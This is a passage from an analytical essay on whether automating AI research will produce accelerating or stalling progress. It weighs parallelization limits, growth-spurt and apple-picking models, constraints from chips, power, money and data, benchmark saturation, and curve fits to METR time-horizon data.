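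Past algorithms might also have favoured large models because developers expected more compute every year and looked for methods that would exploit it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed amount of compute would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do. Economists call this directed technical change. Even the 76-fold gain at small scale works out at nearly 1.5-fold a year, so progress on fixed compute was slower but far from zero. However, slower growth in efficiency also implies a lower r, so this progress might not speed up.

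### Work that has to happen in sequence

A training run also takes time. Suppose a new model takes six months to develop, three for research and three for training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the whole cycle takes 3.3 months, which is only 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous research would only cut the cycle to three months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and the arithmetic is the same as for a σ of 0.5.

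*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why more chips don't fully solve the problem. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Extra chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one requires faster chips or some other technical advance. Thinking has a similar limit. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide up the work, avoid repeating one another and combine their results.

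The Jones law has no such limit, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. The ceiling rises as people or AI systems develop better tools for sharing work. If it rises as fast as effort does, nothing changes. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may bring a higher but constant growth rate. Hardly anyone has studied how fast the ceiling rises in practice.

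New copies of an AI system start with the same knowledge and can read each other's experiment logs at once, so moving from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling considerably in one step. Forethought adds that more efficient algorithms shorten training runs, since a given capability takes less computation. Developers could use that saving to train equally capable models faster, but in the past they have mostly built larger ones.

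### Growth spurts

If AI can improve only some parts of model training, Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Their example is a system with two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

*A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the two processes, and *A* is the efficiency of the whole. If both start at 1, *A* is 0.5. If AI can improve only the second process, a tenfold gain there raises *A* to 0.91, and further gains cannot raise it above 1. A one per cent gain in *A₂* adds half a per cent to *A* at the start, but less than a tenth of a per cent after the tenfold gain.

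AI will probably first improve the parts of AI research where testing an idea takes little computing power. An agent can test a faster program in minutes and try thousands of ways of prompting a finished model. Changes to a model's basic design take much more computing power to test, because they may need a large training run.

A stall need not be permanent. Once A₂ is 10, doubling A₁ raises overall efficiency by 83 per cent, so a company would have a strong reason to use its AI systems to improve the first process. If they succeed, a second spurt follows. AI might also reduce the computing power needed for checking, for example by learning to predict the results of a large run from small ones. The formula shows how a spurt ends if AI's abilities stay narrow, but not how long they will stay narrow.

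### How high the agents can reach

The apple-picking comparison is a formal model of the same problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, divide the possible improvements to an algorithm into low apples, which AI agents can find, and high ones, which only people can. The share left on the tree is

b · e^(−p·x − q·y) + (1 − b) · e^(−p·x)

where *b* is the share of apples within the agents' reach, *x* and *y* are spending on people and agents, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar.

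Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples and, for the same money, find those five times as fast as people. Suppose also that people working alone leave 61 per cent of the apples unpicked after spending $50,000. Agents with the same budget leave 45 per cent. At about $90,000, both leave 41 per cent. With more money, people can keep reducing that share, but agents can't get it below 40 per cent.

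The best plan is therefore to use agents first and then return to people, who make the same percentage progress per dollar as before. Each new AI system brings a one-time jump but does not permanently raise the rate of progress. If new systems come out often, the jumps can look like steady progress. The process sustains itself only if each generation of agents, without human help, improves the next generation by more than it was itself improved by the previous one.

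Evidence from early 2026 fits this picture fairly well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. Most were adjustments to settings that Karpathy had missed. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, two contributions credited to AI saved about 1 per cent each, whereas Muon, a new training method developed by people, had saved 21 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on such problems, and running the same agent again does not double that contribution.

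That shows what the agents could do that spring, and they have improved since. The mathematical problems that AI had solved by late 2026 were not easy. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, and no such check exists for a new design for a large model. Discoveries can also create more improvements that the agents are able to find, which the fruit-picking model leaves out. A discovery such as Muon, for example, creates new settings to tune.

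### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI already improves itself but expects losses in the process to prevent runaway progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he predicts, for three reasons, that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

One reason AI research might not speed up is that the part AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on one test without making the model more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers are good at making many ideas work together without weakening the model's existing abilities. He recalls that AutoML, a field that aimed to automate model design, caused great excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

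His second reason is that each additional agent tends to add less. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have the same ideas. The third reason, which he considers minor, is that people decide who gets a company's chips, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth to an AI system working alone.

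The point about narrow research seems the strongest, for the same reason that growth spurts can stall. The limit on how many agents one person can direct is a weaker objection, because AI systems could learn to set tasks for other agents. The agents' similarity to one another is a handicap now, but Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since they can retrain each copy differently.

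In Burtsev's model, a loop with losses can still amplify itself if the gains are large enough, so losses alone don't show that progress will level off. Lambert's argument that it will level off depends on losses growing as companies add agents and compute, which he expects to happen.

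## Limits on chips, power, money and data

So far, companies have made up for weak or lossy feedback by buying more chips, using more electricity, raising more money and training on more data each year. If AI contributes too little to research to sustain progress by itself, the pace depends on how long these outside inputs can keep growing.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chip after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

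Training runs have grown faster than that. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train the leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020. At these rates, the largest runs double their share of the world's AI computing every year, so a share of 1 per cent would reach 100 per cent within seven years. Companies would hit the limit sooner, because they also need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI argues that total chip production would have to speed up for scaling to continue, which would take dramatic economic changes now that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year.

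Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. The processors themselves were not the constraint, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for March 2026. Manufacturers can build more memory and packaging plants, so this shortage probably limits how fast supply grows more than how large it can become.

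Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The measure for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is running. A company's AI workforce could therefore grow faster than its capacity for experiments, but this helps only to the extent that thinking can replace experiments. Epoch AI still thinks a shortage of capacity is probably near for agents that have to keep a lot of material in context. It expects the price of the best models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

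### Power

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site in November 2026, run by Amazon and Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene about 824. Epoch AI estimates capacity partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. About 80 per cent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ranking is uncertain.

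The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI reports separately that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so each megawatt supports about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. If the largest sites could get no more power, replacing old chips could still increase their computing capacity by about 40 per cent a year.

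The sites now under construction imply slower growth in power. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest of them, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be around 3,600 megawatts by then. Companies may still close the gap, because Epoch AI counts only projects that have broken ground, and some of the largest sites were built from empty land in under two years. Fairwater's size fits an older trend in which power doubled every year. Epoch AI calculated that the largest AI supercomputer would need 9,000 megawatts in 2030 if that trend continued.

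A data center that takes two years to build can stand idle if the electricity company needs longer to connect it, and local opposition has stopped some projects. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Power, chips or construction could have caused that delay. A year's delay at one site matters less to the industry than to the company waiting for it, because other sites keep opening.

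### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $224 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025 (Quartz, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Fitzgerald calculates that they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the full year.

Capital spending at these four companies and Oracle has grown faster than their operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in before it invests any. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and early 2026, spending grew about 70 per cent a year and cash flow about 23 per cent. If both trends had continued, spending would have overtaken cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon came close earlier, as The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash it had left after capital spending fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March, from about $26 billion a year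 before.

Companies can spend more than they earn for as long as investors will fund them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder. The bond investor PIMCO sees signs that recent very large bond issues have begun to test how much long-term AI debt the market will buy. All five companies remain profitable, though. After studying Anthropic's expansion in August 2026, Epoch AI concluded that funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

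The size of the economy soon limits growth that fast. The table uses a constant, round figure of $120 trillion a year for world output.

| Spending in 2026 | Yearly growth | Time to reach 1 per cent of world output | Time to reach 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four large companies, $730 billion | 3-fold | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Four large companies, $730 billion | 1.7-fold | 0.9 years | 5.3 years |
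| Anthropic, $40 billion | 4-fold | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Anthropic, $40 billion | 3-fold | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |

Computing infrastructure made up 1.4 per cent of US output in early 2026, already twice its earlier share. If the four companies tripled their spending every year, it would pass 10 per cent of world output in 2029. A single developer starts from a smaller base, so it could keep tripling its spending for longer, but only by about two years.

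Financial analysts expect spending to stop growing well before then. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the large cloud companies rising from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If spending stayed flat, purchases of computing power would grow only as fast as computing power per dollar, which Genewein and colleagues estimate grows about 1.5-fold a year. But analysts' recent forecasts have been much too low. Their consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July.

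### The AI winters

Funding can also fall because people lose confidence in the technology. This has happened to AI more than once, in periods that researchers call AI winters.

In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and funding for it collapsed. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and the government cut support at most universities. American defence officials turned away from open-ended AI research in the same decade. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and on specialised computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain, and the market for the specialised computers collapsed in 1987 as cheaper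 general-purpose machines caught up.

Computers kept improving through these winters because other customers paid for better chips, so researchers had far more computing power when interest in AI returned. A winter now could do more damage, because AI accounts for so much of the demand for the most advanced chips. But AI now has many paying customers. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) describes strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. A few sceptical officials could not end that demand as they could end a research grant. However, companies are buying chips ahead of the income they expect from them, so they could cut back quickly even if AI were still improving, but more slowly than they had planned for.

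### Data

Developers have trained language models mostly on public text from the internet. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of this text were usable, and that developers would run out of it between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a date in that range. Under the rule developers adopted in 2022 for dividing compute between model size and training text, the amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, text has to grow about 2.2-fold. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that rate, a developer would need all 300 trillion tokens in 2028.

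Running out of text would slow progress but not stop it. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, a model's prediction error has one part that shrinks as the model gets larger and another that shrinks as the training text grows. Suppose each part starts at 1, and making the model or its text eight times as large halves the corresponding part. With 64 times the compute, a developer with plenty of text can increase both eightfold and cut the total error from 2 to 1. A developer with no more text has to put all the extra compute into a larger model, which cuts the error only to 1.25, and no model, however large, could get it below 1 without more text.

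Something like this may have happened with Llama 3.1, because Meta trained versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters on the same text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compared the time horizons of different-sized models in this family and in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose steadily with compute but levelled off a little among the largest models. The levelling-off shrank when the researchers adjusted for the imbalance between model size and amount of text.

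AI can also write training data, known as synthetic data. A model trained on the unfiltered output of earlier models mostly picks up their existing knowledge and mistakes. But a model can learn something new from that output if a reliable check separates the good answers from the bad. Developers build training environments for this, software settings in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. If the model attempts a hard problem a thousand times and succeeds twice, developers have two worked solutions that no person had to write. The 998 failed attempts also use compute, so this method partly turns a shortage of data into a need for more compute.

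The approach works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Finding out whether a medicine helped or a business plan worked takes as long as the treatment or the plan itself. A data shortage is therefore more likely to hold back broad capabilities than narrow ones.

Beren Millidge claimed in 2025 that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and the growth rates given earlier allow a rough check. Gundlach estimates that algorithmic progress is 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are fixed. On a logarithmic scale, better data could therefore account for at most about half of the full rate if that rate is 2.7-fold, and at most about four-fifths if it is tenfold. These are upper limits because the remainder also includes methods that work better at larger scale. The estimates also don't cover quite the same thing. Millidge's claim looks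 more plausible if the faster estimates are right. If he is right, an AI system that could redesign models but not improve their data would be working on the smaller source of progress. But AI systems can also write, filter and grade data, so better data can be part of the feedback loop too.

### How far a compute slowdown would delay progress

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated what would happen to time horizons if compute grew more slowly. Their model assumes that a system's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic efficiency follows the Jones law with compute for experiments as the only input. Once growth in efficiency has settled down,

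growth rate of time horizon = s · (1 + r) · growth rate of compute

*s* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by one per cent. They estimate it at about 0.45. The 1 represents larger training runs, and *r*, the returns to research, represents the better algorithms that come from more experiments. If *s* and *r* stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

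The researchers used the Llama and Qwen models to test whether *s* is constant, since models within a family share the same algorithms. A single value of *s* accounted for 91 per cent of the variation within families, or 95 per cent after the adjustment for text. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two families, and the researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from other benchmarks.

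One forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its computing costs, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if past trends continued. The delay in completing them 80 per cent of the time would be seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. Suppose time horizons double every 7 months for two years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away would arrive after 60 months instead of 42, and one ten doublings away would arrive after 116 months instead of 70.

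The delays also grow if each increase in compute adds less than the last, for which there is weak evidence. AI then reaches a 50 per cent success rate on week-long tasks seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast. Including human researchers as an input changes little, and halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent.

The lengths of these delays are more useful than the dates, because the forecast assumed that time horizons double every seven months, whereas Tadepalli's figure since 2023 is 131 days. The forecast also assumes that labour, whether human or AI, does not limit research, which is a larger source of uncertainty. As Whitfill and colleagues say, this assumption rules out acceleration from software alone. Kwa and colleagues also expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but they thought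 AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The best systems may already be in or near that range, though METR can no longer measure them reliably. If these systems start to speed up research substantially, the forecast delays will be too long.

### When AI pays for its own chips

The analysis so far treats chips as an outside input, but better AI can earn more revenue, which can buy more chips and improve AI further. Davidson and colleagues include this economic loop, along with the loops between fields of research, in their condition for explosive growth.

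A simplified version of that condition shows how much the economic loop can add. Suppose AI does all the research, and every one per cent gain in software efficiency eventually brings in enough money for *k* per cent more chips. The extra chips run more AI researchers and more experiments, so research effort rises by the full *k* per cent. Better software also adds AI labour directly, but if experiments are scarce, only a fraction *w* of that turns into research effort. Progress then accelerates if

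r · (w + k) > 1

Ho and Whitfill give an *r* of 1.89 and a *w* of about a third for language models. With a fixed stock of chips, *k* is 0 and the product is 0.63, so progress fades. A *k* of 0.2 raises the product to just over 1. Even if thinking could not replace experiments at all, so that *w* was 0, a *k* of 0.53 would be enough to do the same.

Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Their simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years.

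Whether *k* is large enough is harder to establish, because better AI does not automatically bring in more money. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If competition forces a company to cut its prices to a ninth, its revenue rises only if customers use more than nine times as much. The large companies' spending is also growing much faster than their cash flow, so investors are currently funding part of the loop in advance. If spending grew only as fast as cash flow, at 23 per cent a year, purchases of computing power would grow about 1.8-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold. That comparison is imperfect because cash flow includes income from advertising and online shopping.

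The economic loop is also slower than the software loop. A company can copy a better program in minutes, but new data centres and chip factories take years to build. Customers mostly pay for broad capabilities. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, makes the boost to the wider economy depend on the use of AI throughout it. If AI became much better at improving algorithms but not at most paid work, the software loop could speed up while bringing in little extra money for chips.

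## Saturated benchmarks, fitted curves and real ceilings

If AI were already running into limits on chips, money, data or ideas, its test scores should be rising more slowly. But scores also flatten when a test has no hard questions left, even if the systems keep improving.

### When a test runs out of room

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) treats flattening scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, as evidence of diminishing returns. By El Louadi's count, scores rose 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 points in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

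A gain as large as the one in 2021 was no longer possible after March 2023, when OpenAI reported a score of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4. Later models could gain at most 13.6 points. The practical maximum is lower still, because some questions have wrong answers in the official key.

The ECI's formula relating capability to expected score shows the same effect. The table follows two imaginary series of models on a test with a slope of 1. Capability rises by one unit every year in the steady series, while each year's rise in the accelerating series is 50% larger than the one before.

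| Year | Steady progress: score | Gain | Accelerating progress: score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | – | 50.0 | – |
| 1 | 73.1 | 23.1 | 73.1 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 15.0 | 92.4 | 19.3 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 7.2 | 99.1 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 98.2 | 2.9 | 99.97 | 0.8 |

By the fourth year, the accelerating models gain fewer points than the steady ones because they have almost no points left to gain. Shrinking gains on a nearly solved test are therefore compatible with any trend in capability.

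El Louadi also cites a chart of prediction error from 2012 to 2025, which has no sudden bend, as evidence against self-improvement. But El Louadi calculated the line from the growth of training compute and an existing formula for how error falls as compute rises, not from the errors of actual models, so it would have been just as smooth if AI had started to improve its own algorithms. El Louadi's claim that companies have achieved progress by increasing inputs is better supported, although the same was true of Moore's law for decades.

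### Tests with room left

A test is more informative while most of its tasks are still too hard for AI. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as the professionals'. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

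This test exaggerates in the other direction, because scores rise fastest in the middle of the range. If the ECI's formula holds for this test, the same amount of progress again would add 54 points, taking the score to about 95 per cent, and the same amount after that would add fewer than 5 points.

Unsolved mathematical problems have no answer key, and nobody chose them to suit current models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. These results are hard to reconcile with a plateau in AI's mathematical ability.

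Mathematics is unusual, though, because a computer can check a proof. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended work to its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results on judgement come from a single date, so how fast AI's judgement is improving will be clearer when METR repeats the tests.

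### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of progress. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later data. It fitted the curve to the models released up to a certain date and checked its predictions for the next six months. Then it added another data point and repeated the test.

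Progress had accelerated on the first three measures. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started higher than other models and improved two to three times as fast. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

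Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, such as a new training method might bring, while a hyperbola describes a pace that keeps rising, as a feedback loop might produce. The available data could not firmly distinguish the two. Nobody held compute or staff fixed during these years, so even a clear hyperbola would not have shown that progress was sustaining itself.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training. But the index covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier.

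The time horizon has also been doubling faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. More recently, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

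### Scales without a natural unit

Whether progress counts as accelerating still depends on the scale. On the ECI, the size of each step depends on the S-shaped formula that Epoch AI assumes for every test. A different formula could fit the scores about as well and rank the models in nearly the same order, but stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

Many new tests also appeared at about the same time as reasoning models and focused on problems that suit those models. If the new tests separate models more sharply than the old ones did, the ECI could bend upwards without any change in the underlying pace of progress. METR's task set combines short and long tasks from different collections, which could produce a similar bend. The agreement between the two measures may therefore be weaker confirmation than it appears.

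There is direct evidence that a tenfold rise in the time horizon takes more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold rises. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024. Progress in those two years was probably slower than the doublings suggest, which would make the later acceleration sharper.

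The unit can also change how large a single advance looks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that step was larger than all previous progress in AI put together, but it was only about one and a quarter doublings.

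The doubling time changes little when the method changes. METR treats the time a task takes people as exactly known, though it often rests on a few attempts or an expert's guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would double but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.

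The case for continued improvement is strong, because changing the scale can't make a long run of better models look like a standstill. Evidence that improvement is accelerating depends more on the choice of scale.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a plateau about as well as an exponential. They took the 15 models that had set records between GPT-2 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve:

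time horizon = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

*K* is the ceiling, *k* sets how steep the curve is and *t₀* is the inflection point, where growth starts to slow. The best fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at that point, so the fit also implies a value for the ceiling, *K*. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures at the time as 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at a little over three hours.

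METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, when it estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, it estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was well above the implied ceiling.

The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes. A 10-minute miss on GPT-5 therefore counted 100 times as much as a one-minute miss on GPT-4, even though one minute was a quarter of GPT-4's horizon. The result depended mostly on a few models from late 2024 and 2025, whose horizons had risen almost linearly in minutes. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 25 per cent error the same weight for every model.

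There is also a more general problem with estimating a ceiling from early data. If *E* is the value an exponential would give, a sigmoid with the same early growth gives

time horizon = E / (1 + E/K)

When *E* is one hour, a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours gives 59.4 minutes and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours gives 59.99 minutes. No test of AI is precise enough to detect that difference. When *E* reaches 10 hours, the two curves are only about 9 per cent apart, far less than the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. METR declined to fit this kind of curve for the same reason, noting that small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings.

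Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's time horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. They placed the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Under this model, horizons would keep pace with METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then level off.

The idea behind the model is sound. Suppose total progress is the product of four technologies, each growing at the same exponential rate until it levels off. Total growth starts at four times that rate, drops to three times when the first technology levels off, then to two, one and zero. Without new technologies, exponential progress would gradually slow and stop, much as it does when one S-curve ends before the next begins. Whether AI plateaus then depends on whether researchers find another advance as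 large as reasoning, which Ge and colleagues say curve-fitting can't predict.

The model's forecasts, though, were already too low before the point where it predicted growth would level off. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives slightly under seven hours for July 2026. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that in February 2026. METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in its November update, which included much longer tasks. Ge and colleagues had presented the model as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction, and had warned that they fitted many parameters to few data points.

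By then METR's original task set was close to saturated. Time horizons have no upper limit, but when a model solves nearly every task in a set, its horizon could be almost any length beyond the longest task. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 so that it could measure longer horizons, but by May the enlarged set was also too easy for the best models.

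### Earlier claims of a wall

People have said several times that AI had stopped improving or was about to. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than earlier language models. Marcus had also criticised these systems as unreliable, and they remained so.

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. He may have been right, and Ge and colleagues' model happens to put the inflection point for basic ability in the same month. But developers were already getting large gains from reasoning, so AI kept improving even if pre-training had plateaued.

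GPT-5 was the next disappointment, in August 2025. One commenter on tdko's Shortform doubted that any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's time horizon, as *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of accelerating progress, seemed to require. The commenter was right, since the longest horizon METR had measured by the end of the year was about five hours, little more than twice GPT-5's. ryan_greenblatt, who had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by that August, concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Opus 4.6 appears to have passed eight hours six months after GPT-5.

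After that, even forecasts that assumed rapid progress were too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered this much too conservative. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the record was 12 hours, found no sign of a limit.

This record is a reason to distrust claims based on one disappointing release or one exhausted method, but it doesn't show that there will always be another method. Several forecasts that proved too low also measured progress by METR's tasks, which are tidier than most work.

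Ramez Naam makes a newer version of that objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating from ECI scores, Naam estimates that the best models in September 2026 can complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The companies' own data imply task lengths of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and slower growth.

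That seriously challenges the use of test scores as a measure of useful work. The exact ratio is less informative, because Naam compares a reconstructed score with a different mix of tasks. An 80 per cent threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could do as stated. If one task in five were impossible at every length, even a perfect system would have no 80 per cent horizon.

### How far software is from its limits

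There must be some limit to what better software can get from a fixed set of chips, even if no test shows it yet. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how far away that limit is and simulates progress towards it.

They first compare AI with people. They assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ calculations to train, whereas a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. That suggests a 10,000-fold gap, which they widen to between 100-fold and a million-fold because both figures are uncertain.

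Davidson and Houlden then estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. The largest potential gain comes from the amount of data. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data by the age of 30, assuming one a second. By the rule that developers use for language models, that is far too little data for so large a network, and correcting the imbalance might save a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might save another factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Four smaller gains bring the total to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁴, but they lower the top of the range to 10¹⁰ because some gains may overlap.

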